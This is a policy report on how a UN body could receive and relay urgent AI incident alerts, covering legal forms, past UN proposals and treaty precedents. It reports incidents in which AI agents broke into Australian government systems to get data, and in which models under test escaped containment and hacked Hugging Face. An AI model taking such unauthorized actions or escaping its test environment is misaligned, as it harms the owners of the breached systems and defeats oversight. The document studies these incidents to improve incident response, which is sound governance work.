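# United Nations system options for hosting a global AI alerting function

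## What is a global AI alerting function, and why consider the UN for it?

A global AI alerting function is a standing service for receiving, checking and passing on urgent notices of AI incidents that may affect several countries. A company or government that discovers a serious incident would notify a host organization, which would check the report and warn the governments that need to act. As of December 2026, nobody does this for the whole world. The idea borrows from treaties that require states to report nuclear accidents and dangerous disease outbreaks, but no treaty requires them to report AI incidents in the same way.

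Such a function needs a high threshold, because few AI incidents are international emergencies and governments would soon ignore a host that forwarded everything. The number of documented AI incidents rose from about 400 to more than 7,900 between 2019 and 2024, according to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based body that brings together companies, academics and officials. Many of those incidents concern privacy, human rights or transparency and don't require an urgent alert. The same report cites an EU tally of 11,079 cyberattacks in the year to June 2024, of which 322 (about 3%) hit more than one member state. The tally covers cyberattacks of every kind, so it is only a loose guide.

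*The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency*, an unsigned commentary from Global Biz Outlook, offers a usable definition of the events that should trigger an alert: extraordinary events, arising from the development, use or malfunction of AI, that risk severe harm across borders and exceed what any one country can handle. The commentary would include events where AI involvement is only suspected. That seems right, because in the first hours of an attack the victim may not know what is attacking it or who is behind it.

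### The chain of steps

An alert passes through six steps.

| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices an AI system doing harm, or active where it has no business | Developers, owners of the affected systems, national agencies |
| Notification | A state or company tells the host that an incident has happened or may be under way | The state or company sends; the host receives |
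| Verification | The host checks, with the source and others, that the incident is real and as described | The host |
| Relay | The host sends the alert to contact points, the named national offices that can send and receive alerts at any hour | The host sends; states staff the contact points |
| Convening | Affected governments, the developer and technical experts meet, probably by video call | The host, or a body it hands over to |
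| Response | People shut down the agents, repair systems, investigate and inform the public | States and companies |

The host cannot do the first step or the last. Only the developer holds full logs of its own agents, and only the owner of a computer system can see most of what goes on inside it. In the last step, response, the developer can switch off its agents and a government can order a hospital network offline, but a UN official can do neither.

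The host has to do the middle steps of the chain itself. A developer reporting its own accident has reasons to play it down, and a government may have reasons to deny that anything happened on its territory, so somebody else has to compare the accounts. The host also has to relay the alert, since a developer in California is unlikely to know whom to contact in a country where it has no office. Convening is easier to hand to another body, because the alert is still useful if the affected governments would rather meet under someone else's chairmanship.

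Alejandro Ortega of the AI safety group Apollo Research proposes a national version of the chain in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). Under the proposal, US law would require developers to report an incident to a government agency at once, with a limit of 24 hours from its discovery. The agency would then coordinate emergency containment, investigate with extensive access to the AI system, and require developers to fix their security. Ortega models each part on existing US rules for nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research. An international host would almost certainly have much less power, since few governments seem likely to let UN staff inspect a frontier model or give orders to its developer. The 24-hour deadline would be easier to adopt internationally.

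Ortega's proposal covers only systems that a developer has released to the public. Both of the 2026 incidents described below arose during training or testing inside OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, so a global alerting function with the same scope would have missed them.

### Two incidents from 2026

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI model had to find out how much the Australian government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria. It could not find the figures on the public statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, so it broke in and took internal files, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI says no records about individual patients left the portal.

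The other breach hit Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, with some of their usual restrictions turned off. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and gained access to data in Hugging Face's working systems.

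| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | Between May and July |
| Detection | By 12 August, by OpenAI | By 16 July, by Hugging Face; exact date unclear |
| First notice to an affected government | 10 September | Date unclear; the White House was monitoring by 23 July |
| Public disclosure | 24 September, by Australia's prime minister | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI as the source |

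The Medicare dates come mainly from the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) and from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. They show almost twelve weeks between the breach and the first notice. How much of that time could an alerting function have saved?

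About eight of the twelve weeks passed before OpenAI knew about the breach, and a host that relied on notifications could not have acted during that time. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face affair. Better monitoring might have caught it sooner. OpenAI says its current systems would have detected the activity and paged staff for urgent review (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

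For the remaining four weeks, OpenAI already knew about the breach. Its security team had documented it by 12 August but did not write to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. According to Smalley and Greig, the company says it waited because it wanted to investigate and give the government a full picture. It now concedes that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Ortega's deadline would have required notice by 13 August.

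Australia lost more time after the message arrived. OpenAI sent it at 2:42 in the morning, Australian time, to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later, in what the documents call a "daily sweep". Services Australia has a cyber operations centre that works day and night, but the email did not go there. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and told the national cyber security centre the same day. Information Age found that the prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. Australia is rich and has all the right offices, but it lost more than a week because it lacked one address that somebody watches at night, which is the cheapest part of the problem to fix.

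According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's agents had also entered or probed the systems of three other Australian agencies, and the company told each one separately: the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September and a national health data institute on 24 September. A single notification to a national contact point could have covered all four agencies.

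The Hugging Face case involved a different problem. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out an intrusion from start to finish, but it did not say whose agents they were. Its chief executive later said that the company had suspected a leading AI developer. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). For at least five days, the public knew about the attack but not whose agents were behind it. A host that took reports from both victims and developers might have connected the attack to OpenAI sooner, though that depends on when OpenAI itself found out, which is unclear.

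The start date is also imprecise. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News story, places the hack between May and July, while Otto (2026), in *OpenAI*, reporting on the company's technical account, says that the behaviour leading to the intrusion formed in May. Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*, reports that the White House was following events by 23 July. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reports that the FBI declined to comment that day. These reports don't establish who told the US government, or when.

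### Why the UN comes into it

These two incidents do not by themselves justify a global body. The Medicare breach involved one company and one national government, and a domestic reporting law and a staffed phone line would have removed most of the avoidable delay. Australia is moving in that direction, with a taskforce to review how it handles AI-related cyber incidents and AI safety legislation planned for 2027.

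The case for a global alerting function starts with incidents that reach many countries at once, including countries the developer has never dealt with. There are already hints of this. Over the same summer, OpenAI's agents tried and failed to breach the website of the US Department of Education, so one company's agents had targeted government systems on two continents. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, revealed in July that its agents had compromised at least three organizations, which it had still not named by late September. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) describes the Australian breach as part of "an emerging global challenge".

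Several arguments favour the UN over a club of countries with strong AI agencies. Global Biz Outlook argues that the UN would include everyone, avoid duplication between rival coalitions, support countries without advanced AI capabilities and lend legitimacy to emergency measures. The World Internet Conference adds that a single country's rules cannot contain risks that spread through shared models and data, and calls for a UN-centred system. The Queenslander's *‘Only do it together’* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister made a broader appeal, in a speech to the UN, for countries to tackle AI together.

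Inclusion is the strongest of these reasons, because an alert has to reach whichever country the agents are in, and nobody can choose those countries in advance. Legitimacy is a weaker reason, since it matters little if the states where the large developers are based decline to use the channel. A club might also work faster among its own members, but it would be weak at reaching countries outside it.

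"The UN" refers to several organizations with different powers. In the General Assembly, all 193 member states have one vote each. Most of its resolutions are recommendations, but it controls the UN's budget and can create new bodies, called subsidiary organs, by resolution under the UN Charter. The Security Council can impose obligations on every member state. It has fifteen members, five of which (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent and can veto its substantive decisions. The UN Secretariat is the UN's own staff, led by the Secretary-General.

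The specialized agencies are outside this core. Each has its own treaty, members and budget, and an agreement under Articles 57 and 63 of the Charter links it to the UN. The Secretary-General cannot give them orders. A few related organizations, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, work with the UN but are not specialized agencies.

The candidates to host an alerting function come from different parts of this structure:

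- The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) is the Secretary-General's technology office and belongs to the Secretariat.
- The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), with 194 member states, is the specialized agency for telecommunications.
- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) consists of 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints; it writes yearly reports and shorter briefs, including one in September 2026 on the Hugging Face breach.
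- A new body could be a subsidiary organ, which needs only a resolution, or an organization with its own treaty.

Some UN departments and agencies also run 24-hour watch centres for other kinds of emergency. One of these centres could carry the messages for whichever organisation governments choose as the host.

### Five criteria

Legal power comes first because the rest may never start without it. A host needs authority to receive notifications from companies as well as states, and to send alerts without seeking a new mandate each time. It is harder to settle whether the host can also require anyone to notify it. OpenAI decided for itself when to tell Australia, and judged that one of the four cases did not meet its own threshold for disclosure.

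Speed means the time between a notification and the first alert. Verification adds to that time. OpenAI lost a month trying to be complete, and a UN host would be even more tempted to delay because it would risk offending member states. The obvious remedy is to label the first alert as unconfirmed and issue corrections later. How long the host would need to start operating also matters.

Technical staff can read a developer's logs, talk to a victim's engineers and tell a real incident from a false alarm. A host could borrow some of them from national AI institutes or universities, provided it can reach them on weekends.

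Staffing one desk around the clock takes at least five people working in shifts, allowing for leave and sickness, and each of them needs the authority to act alone. The contact points at the other end also need to be staffed at all hours.

Political acceptance requires countries with large AI developers to be willing to let alerts go out, and countries that receive the alerts to believe them. A host that either group saw as serving the other would not meet this requirement, however good its engineers were.

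### The test case

At 02:00 UTC on a Sunday, a developer finds its AI agents active in computer systems in a dozen countries. Some of those countries have no government agency for AI. The developer does not yet know what the agents have taken or changed, or whether other countries are affected.

The hour is deliberately awkward. It is Saturday evening at the UN Secretariat in New York and the middle of the night at ITU headquarters in Geneva. A global alerting function should do better than the Medicare case, in which nobody at Services Australia had seen OpenAI's email after 24 hours and the prime minister's office still did not know after seven days.

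At hour 1, the questions for any host are about access and authority:

- Who picks up, and can that person act without first finding a director?
- May the host accept a notification from a company, or must a government send it?
- Does it have a working contact point in all twelve countries, including those with no AI agency?
- May it send a warning that it has not yet verified?

By hour 24 the host should know more than the developer has told it:

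- Has anyone outside the company examined the logs?
- Which countries have acknowledged the alert, and who is chasing the others?
- Have the agents turned up in a thirteenth country?
- If the developer's home government asks for silence, what does the host do?

By day 7 the emergency has become a political matter, and the staff are tired:

- Has the host, or another body, brought the affected governments together, and did they all come?
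- Who is helping the countries that cannot clean up their own systems?
- Has the host corrected whatever its first alert got wrong, and who decides when the alert ends?
- Could the same people handle a second incident that night?

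## What did the UN's AI advisers propose on emergencies, and what did governments adopt?

In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, appointed 39 experts to a High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) and asked them how the world should govern AI. Two months later they called for a global capacity to respond to AI emergencies. By September 2024 they had dropped it from their recommendations, and governments later adopted only part of the rest.

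### The sixth function

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN AI Advisory Body's 2023 interim report, lists seven functions but proposes no institution to carry them out, because the experts wanted to settle what needed doing before deciding who should do it. The functions range roughly from soft to hard governance, starting with regular scientific assessment and ending with compliance and accountability. The sixth is to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency response.

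The experts argued in a single paragraph that AI tools spread across borders almost instantly, so the damage can too. AI might make it easier to obtain weapons of mass destruction or attack critical infrastructure, and bots might spread falsehoods fast enough to hurt markets and public institutions. The experts also would not rule out a rogue AI escaping human control. They concluded that the world needs a shared ability to monitor, report and quickly respond to such disruptions. They explained why AI emergencies could be international, but not why a global body would handle them better than a few capable governments working together.

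The experts looked to finance, nuclear safety and public health for models. Central banks have "macro-prudential" rules, which protect the financial system as a whole and not just each bank, and the experts imagined a "techno-prudential" version for AI. For reporting, they pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), through which states reassure one another about nuclear safety, and to the World Health Organization's disease surveillance. Only the nuclear and health examples resemble an alerting function, because macro-prudential rules make a crisis less likely but don't help anyone report one.

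The experts did not say how soon the world would need these functions. They did estimate how long each would take to set up, including six to twelve months for scientific assessment and more than 36 months for emergency response. OpenAI's agents broke into the Medicare portal 30 months after the interim report, six months before the 36-month mark in December 2026.

The long estimate makes more sense given the description beside it, which covers an emergency response capacity, "off-switches and other stabilization measures". An international off-switch would need powers that governments are very unlikely to give the UN. A desk that takes calls and passes on warnings needs much less, but the experts did not list it separately or give it a shorter timetable. The nearest item, a mechanism for sharing information, is part of enforcement, which also has an estimate of more than 36 months.

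### What the consultations made of it

In February 2024 the Advisory Body tested its ideas at a workshop in London with the Royal Society (Britain's national academy of sciences) and a British research programme. Participants included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, along with academics and campaigners. The Royal Society's *The United Nations’ role in international AI governance* summarises the discussion without attributing views to individuals.

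Participants' main complaint was that nobody had defined an AI incident. Without a definition, it is unclear whether a self-driving car crash is an AI incident or a traffic accident, or whether near misses count. Participants also couldn't tell what would happen to a report once it reached the UN. That is a serious problem for any host, because companies have little reason to report incidents to an office that can't explain what it will do with the reports. Participants suggested defining levels of incident, offering anonymous channels and giving companies incentives to share near misses. They noted that airlines, unlike AI developers, have to share information to take part in their market.

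The high threshold set out in the first section removes much of the definition problem, because a host that handles only severe, cross-border emergencies can leave the car crash to the transport authorities. Some cases will still be hard, but a duty officer can send a warning without first deciding whether an event counts as an AI incident.

The workshop also raised two doubts about whether the UN should have this job. One was that governments might do better to strengthen existing regulators, in health or biological weapons for example, than to build separate reporting for AI. This makes sense for a faulty medical device, but less so for the 2026 incidents. The four Australian agencies that OpenAI's agents entered or probed handle everything from health insurance to crime statistics, and no single sector's regulator covers them all.

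The other doubt was about leadership. Participants thought a UN body could pass knowledge to the teams that respond to incidents and leave the response to them. This role is fairly close to an alerting function, but sharing general lessons is less urgent than sending alerts.

Two civil society groups, Global Partners Digital and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, reviewed seventeen existing institutions as possible models for AI. In *AI Global Governance*, written for the two groups, Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024) objected to the choice of the IAEA. They argued that the agency promotes nuclear energy while also acting as its watchdog, and that it failed to respond in time to the 2011 Fukushima disaster. They preferred the example of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, during the Covid-19 pandemic.

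At the time of the Fukushima accident, the IAEA had technical staff, a legal mandate and decades of practice. If it was still too slow, legal power and expertise do not guarantee speed, and a host for AI alerts would have to plan for speed separately.

Canales and colleagues also proposed splitting the sixth function in two. The UN would first set up emergency monitoring that could collect information in real time. A response mechanism would come later, together with accountability, because governments did not yet agree enough to create one. The split is sensible, and it suggests that alerts belong in the first stage, because collecting information in real time has little point if nobody passes on the urgent parts.

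More than 40 UN organisations, led by ITU and the UN's education and culture agency, UNESCO, drafted the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024). They called flexible decision-making essential in emergencies. They also cautioned that the arrangements for monitoring aviation, shipping and nuclear energy deal with specific subjects, while AI systems are decentralised. They urged the UN to invest in its own detailed AI expertise, which implies that it didn't have enough. None of the fifteen recommendations in the paper's summary would have a UN organisation receive or send incident alerts.

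### Seven recommendations and an office

The UN AI Advisory Body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024, days before governments were due to adopt the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology. Ermert's *UN enters the game as a global AI governance platform* compared the report's seven recommendations with the latest published draft of the Compact.

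| Recommendation | Tasks concerning new risks or incidents | In the draft Compact? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. International scientific panel | Occasional reports on new risks | Yes |
| 2. Policy dialogue, twice a year | Voluntary sharing of significant incidents | Yes |
| 3. AI standards exchange | None | No, but the draft asked standards bodies to coordinate more |
| 4. Capacity development network | None | No |
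| 5. Global fund for AI | None | Yes |
| 6. Global AI data framework | None | No, but the draft had a separate chapter on data |
| 7. AI office in the UN Secretariat | None | No |

The second recommendation contains most of what remains of the sixth function. Participants in the dialogue would voluntarily share significant incidents that had "stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies to respond". Because this wording covers past incidents, a government might be describing something that happened six months earlier. That would help others learn, but it would not help a country whose systems the agents are still inside. In the test case, the developer could choose to mention its discovery at the next meeting.

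The experts still argued that AI governance must span the globe to be effective, including in detecting and responding to incidents that cross jurisdictions. But none of their seven recommendations gives anyone the job of detecting such incidents or responding to them.

The advisers' account of the consultations explains much of this. They wrote that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They also considered what the UN could realistically achieve within a year, which excluded emergency response because they had expected it to take more than three years to set up.

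The UN AI Advisory Body proposed a small AI office instead, within the UN Secretariat and reporting to the Secretary-General. It called the office the "glue" between its other proposals. The office would support the panel, the dialogue and the other new initiatives, keep in touch with companies, civil society and academics, and advise the Secretary-General on AI. UN agencies would lend some of the staff.

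The experts suggested that the office's early tasks should be to help recruit the scientific panel, organise the dialogues, publish an annual list of investment priorities, classify risks and map the organisations involved. It would also report to member states every quarter. The list does not include a duty officer, a directory of emergency contacts or a procedure for urgent messages. The experts did want the office to respond to unforeseen developments in AI, but they said so in a passage about adjusting governance frameworks, which is much slower work than handling emergencies.

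The advisers also recommended focusing on civilian AI. That is a reasonable way to avoid disputes among member states, but an alerting host would find it hard to apply, because in the first hours of an emergency nobody may know whether the AI agents in a power grid belong to a company or an army.

The report also notes the problem that each UN agency deals mainly with its own type of ministry: education and culture for UNESCO, telecommunications for ITU, and labour for the International Labour Organization. None of these ministries is an obvious place to send a warning about AI agents in hospital networks. An office of this kind, belonging to no single agency, could have built a list of contacts across all of them, but the experts didn't ask for this.

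### "An international AI agency?"

The Advisory Body's terms of reference had raised the possibility of a new international agency for AI. The experts discussed the idea at the end of their final report but did not recommend creating an agency at that time. They wrote that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might need an institution that could monitor, report, verify and enforce.

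Much of the discussion concerns precedents. Limits on chemical weapons took more than 90 years to develop from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The IAEA depends on a bargain in which countries share the benefits of nuclear energy in exchange for guarantees against its further use in weapons. The UN AI Advisory Body doubted that a similar bargain would work for AI. Nuclear energy involves specific materials, and states control much of what a country needs to produce it. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and difficult to hide, while AI weapons may be inexpensive and easy to hide. The aviation and shipping agencies are imperfect models too, because civilian planes and ships are easy to tell from military ones, while civilian and military uses of general-purpose AI are harder to separate.

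These are good objections to copying an inspection regime, but they matter much less for alerts, because a host can pass on a warning without inspecting data centres or knowing what else the developer is building.

The experts also cited the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 to monitor and warn of risks to the world's financial system. It works without a treaty and is a useful precedent for a warning system based on agreement among governments, although it monitors systemic financial risks, not intrusions already under way.

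The experts offered three possible thresholds for reopening the question of an agency:

- Someone might develop AI systems that nobody can control or contain.
- Someone deploys systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state.
- AI systems show signs of "superintelligence", which the experts said did not exist in 2024.

Of the events in 2026, the Hugging Face breach comes closest to meeting one of the thresholds, since the public did not know at first whose agents were responsible. It does not meet the second threshold, because OpenAI identified the agents as its own and they escaped during a test. The first requires only the "prospect" of systems that nobody can contain. A government that wanted an agency could fairly argue that this prospect now exists, though opponents could reply that a single badly secured test proves little. The experts left the decision to member states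 and gave nobody the task of judging when a threshold had been crossed.

The advisers wrote that because AI is fast, autonomous and opaque, a response that starts only after a threat emerges may come too late. They proposed monitoring AI through scientific assessments and policy dialogue. That should make governments less surprised by the overall direction of AI, but Services Australia would not have learned from it that an agent had taken its files.

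The agency's possible functions include receiving and investigating incident reports and coordinating emergency responses. The final report therefore kept the sixth function, but as part of an agency that the advisers had decided not to recommend.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy and a member of the Advisory Body, took the same position at the press conference in New York. According to Ermert, he said the experts had concluded that the UN did not need such an agency "for now". The UN could reconsider once AI's risks made certain functions necessary and an agency could take them on.

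### What governments adopted

Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, at the UN's Summit of the Future. In it, they committed to creating two institutions for the international governance of AI, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Panel assesses existing research and reports on it. The Dialogue meets once a year, half as often as the experts had recommended.

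Neither the Compact nor the resolution requires states or companies to notify the UN of an AI incident, or gives a UN body the job of checking reports or warning governments. Countries can share lessons at the Dialogue, which could include lessons from past incidents, but nobody has to raise an incident there.

Of the experts' other ideas, the fund made the most progress. In the Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General for options on voluntary financing to help countries build their AI capacity. They did not include the separate AI office. Ermert thought an office reporting directly to the Secretary-General probably went too far for some member states. Guterres later got ODET, which deals with digital technology in general.

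The experts had not recommended an alerting function, so governments were not refusing one when they passed over the subject. Their reluctance to pay for a large new agency is better documented, and it counts against the most expensive ways of hosting alerts. But it is little evidence of whether they would accept a small desk inside an organisation they already fund.

The Dialogue has brought new countries into discussions on AI, which an alerting function would need. At its first meeting, in July 2026, 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion on AI before, according to remarks by Guterres in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News story. Many of them probably have no official responsible for receiving warnings about AI incidents, and a host would have to find one in each.

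### The call from Barbados

Guterres went further than the Compact on 23 November 2026, when he called on member states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. He made the call at the close of a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown that the UN and Barbados co-hosted. More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety organisations, universities and civil society attended, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a Chinese news report.

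Guterres wants states to develop the framework within a year and back it with credible, independent oversight. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). allAfrica also lists transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can carry out the measures.

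Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres also asked for greater transparency about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from each other and avoid facing the same dangers alone. By including near misses, he gave an answer to the London workshop's question about whether they should count.

This proposal is still meant for learning from incidents. A government could meet it by publishing a careful account three months after the event, and OpenAI's disclosures to Australia would nearly have qualified. An alerting function needs a rough account within hours. An agreement on incident reports could still provide a definition of a serious incident and a list of contacts for alerts, but negotiators would have to add a deadline for the first notice and name somebody to receive it. The news accounts of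 the summit mention neither a deadline nor a recipient, and they do not make clear whether disclosure would be compulsory.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and wanted this to be a condition of sale. That would give a small country some real power. It would not have helped Australia, because the agents that broke into the Medicare portal were running inside OpenAI and the Australian government had no subscription to cancel.

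According to Xinhua, participants also wanted stronger institutions for handling AI risks, especially in poorer countries. The summit's formal outcome, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in those countries' AI capacity. Some of that money could pay for national contact points. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, acknowledged by video that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but he also wanted AI to spread faster, particularly in the global South.

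President Emmanuel Macron of France promoted a different, voluntary agreement, the Paris Call, which by his count 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain market access. The signatories have already promised more on alerts than the UN's members have. The Next Web (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that they promise to share alerts about serious incidents, though without deadlines, and that neither the United States nor China was among the first to sign.

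The American position may matter most, because several of the leading developers are based in the United States. In September 2026 President Donald Trump brought together some top executives to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The article also describes a split between executives who want AI development to slow down and others, including the heads of Nvidia and Meta, who want to press ahead.

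Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, almost eleven months before his deadline for finishing the negotiation.

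## What legal forms could a UN host take, and what could each require of states?

If the negotiation that Guterres wants takes up alerts, governments will have to decide what kind of body receives them and, separately, whether states must send them. The IAEA, for example, had existed for almost thirty years before a convention obliged states to tell it about nuclear accidents.

### An office in the Secretariat

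The simplest host would be an office within the UN Secretariat, like ODET. Article 7 of the United Nations Charter makes the Secretariat one of the UN's principal organs, but no article deals with individual offices. The Secretary-General runs them as chief administrative officer under Article 97 and appoints their staff under Article 101, following regulations set by the General Assembly. The head of an alerting office would therefore be appointed by, and report to, the Secretary-General.

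In principle, no vote is needed if the Secretary-General can find the staff and money within what governments have already approved. Any additional staff or money needs approval from the General Assembly, which approves the UN's budget under Article 17 of the UN Charter. Article 18 requires a two-thirds majority of members present and voting for budget decisions.

The General Assembly can also give the office a mandate, because Article 98 of the UN Charter requires the Secretary-General to perform the functions the Assembly entrusts to the post. This would be useful because, without a mandate, the next Secretary-General could close an office that Guterres had opened.

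Article 100 of the UN Charter gives staff some protection from governments. It forbids them to seek or receive instructions from any government, and members promise not to try to influence them. Under these rules, a duty officer could ignore a developer's home government when it asks for silence, but in practice would want a written procedure to cite. Article 2 bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", and a government could argue that an accident at one of its own companies is such a matter.

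### A subsidiary organ

The Assembly can create a subsidiary organ under Article 22 of the Charter, and the Security Council can do so under Article 29. The Assembly needs only a simple majority of members present and voting, because the Charter does not list creating an organ among the important questions that require a two-thirds majority. Budget decisions do require two-thirds, so a host created by a narrow vote could exist in law but have no money unless donors funded it.

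The founding resolution settles most of the rest, including who chooses the head and how often the organ reports to its parent. Article 101 makes the staff of UN organs part of the Secretariat, so the Secretary-General would probably still appoint the duty officers. Unlike with a simple office, governments would have approved the job themselves, and a new Secretary-General couldn't quietly drop it. But governments would have to negotiate every line of the mandate, and a cautious one could ask for a rule that the host send nothing without the consent of the state concerned, which would defeat the purpose of an alerting function.

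A subsidiary organ of the General Assembly cannot require states to report anything. Under Article 10 of the UN Charter, the Assembly makes recommendations to members, and it cannot give a subsidiary organ more power over them than it has itself. It can, however, require every member to help pay for an alerting desk, because members must bear the UN's expenses as the Assembly apportions them. A state that falls two years behind on its payments can lose its vote.

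### A specialized agency

Governments create a specialized agency by treaty, then connect it to the UN. Article 57 of the UN Charter covers agencies with wide international responsibilities in economic, social, cultural, educational, health and related fields. Under Article 63, the agency makes an agreement with the UN's Economic and Social Council, and the General Assembly must approve the agreement. The UN can also start talks on a new agency under Article 59, but the states concerned must still agree on a treaty and join it.

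Once established, a UN specialized agency answers to its own members, who fund it and whose treaty determines who appoints its head. The General Assembly examines the agency's administrative budget but can only recommend changes. The Economic and Social Council can arrange to receive regular reports from the agencies, and it coordinates them through consultation and recommendations. If governments wanted ITU to run the alerts, ITU's members would have to decide that, and the General Assembly could only encourage them to do so.

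Alerts fit Article 57 reasonably well when they concern attacks on hospitals or statistics portals. An alert about uncontrolled AI agents in a military network would be harder to describe as an economic or social matter.

### A related organization

The IAEA also has its own treaty, but it is linked to the UN differently. IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the United Nations* (1959) contains the agreement between the two organizations, which came into force in November 1957 after the UN General Assembly and the IAEA's General Conference approved it. Under the agreement, the IAEA is autonomous but works "under the aegis" of the UN. It reports every year to the General Assembly, and to the Economic and Social Council on matters within that council's field. It also notifies the Security Council when its work raises questions of peace and security. The ability to notify the Security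 Council directly would be the main advantage of this form for an alerting host.

The IAEA Statute came into force only after eighteen states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. A treaty on AI could use the same kind of rule to avoid starting without the countries where the big developers are based, but those countries could then block it by staying out.

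The IAEA's Board of Governors appoints its Director General for four years, with the approval of the General Conference, where every member has one vote. Members pay on a scale that follows the UN's principles, and the budget needs a two-thirds majority.

The make-up of the IAEA's Board may be its most useful feature as a model for AI. The outgoing Board gives seats to the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology and to the most advanced members from any region those ten leave out. The General Conference elects 22 more. Each governor has one vote, and none has a veto. A similar board for AI would seat the United States and China for as long as they led the field, which might make both more willing to tolerate a host they did not control.

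The IAEA Statute doesn't oblige members to report accidents. Article VIII says only that each member "should" share information that would be helpful "in the judgement of the member". Under the Statute, IAEA inspectors work on the agency's own projects and on arrangements where governments have asked for safeguards, mainly to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to military use. States needed another treaty to require accident reporting.

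### Where a duty to notify comes from

A binding duty on states normally comes from a treaty, from regulations that an organization adopts under its treaty, or from a Security Council decision, which UN members must carry out under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter. A General Assembly resolution can set up the alerting function and urge states to use it, but normally cannot require them to.

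The duty to report can come from a different treaty than the one that founded the host. For example, an AI convention could name a Secretariat office as the recipient of incident notices. Ordinary UN staff in New York already receive documents that states must send, because Article 102 of the Charter obliges every member to register its treaties with the Secretariat.

The World Internet Conference suggests a UN platform with a mandate from the General Assembly, building on ODET and other UN bodies. International conventions could then gradually impose obligations on states. This order makes sense because voluntary notices could begin while diplomats negotiated compulsory ones. The risk is that governments never adopt the conventions.

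A state has to join a treaty to be bound by it, whereas regulations under the World Health Organization's constitution bind every member state that does not object by a deadline. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties to the convention, including four international organizations. The health regulations bind 196 countries, according to WHO's overview, *International Health Regulations*. Some of that gap probably reflects greater interest in health, since every country has diseases and many have no reactors. But the default also matters, and a duty that binds countries unless they object suits an alerting function, because the function needs to include countries that have never thought about AI incidents.

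### The nuclear duty

States adopted the nuclear convention in September 1986 and it was in force a month later. Its working clauses are short, as the text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) shows:

- Article 1 covers accidents at listed facilities and activities, such as reactors, waste stores and transport, where a release of radioactive material may cross a border and matter for another state's safety. Private operators under a state's jurisdiction or control count as well as the state's own plants.
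- Under Article 2, that state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the countries that are or may be affected. It gives the nature of the accident, the time and, where appropriate, the exact location.
- Article 3 allows states to report other nuclear accidents if they wish.
- Under Article 4, the IAEA must pass the notification on, also forthwith, to the parties, to its own members and to any other state that may be physically affected.
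- Article 5 lists the details to follow, including the "assumed or established cause". The state owes only the data it has at the time and must add to it later.
- Under Article 6, the state must answer an affected country's questions promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable.
- Article 7 requires each party, and the IAEA, to keep a contact point available continuously. The IAEA maintains the list.

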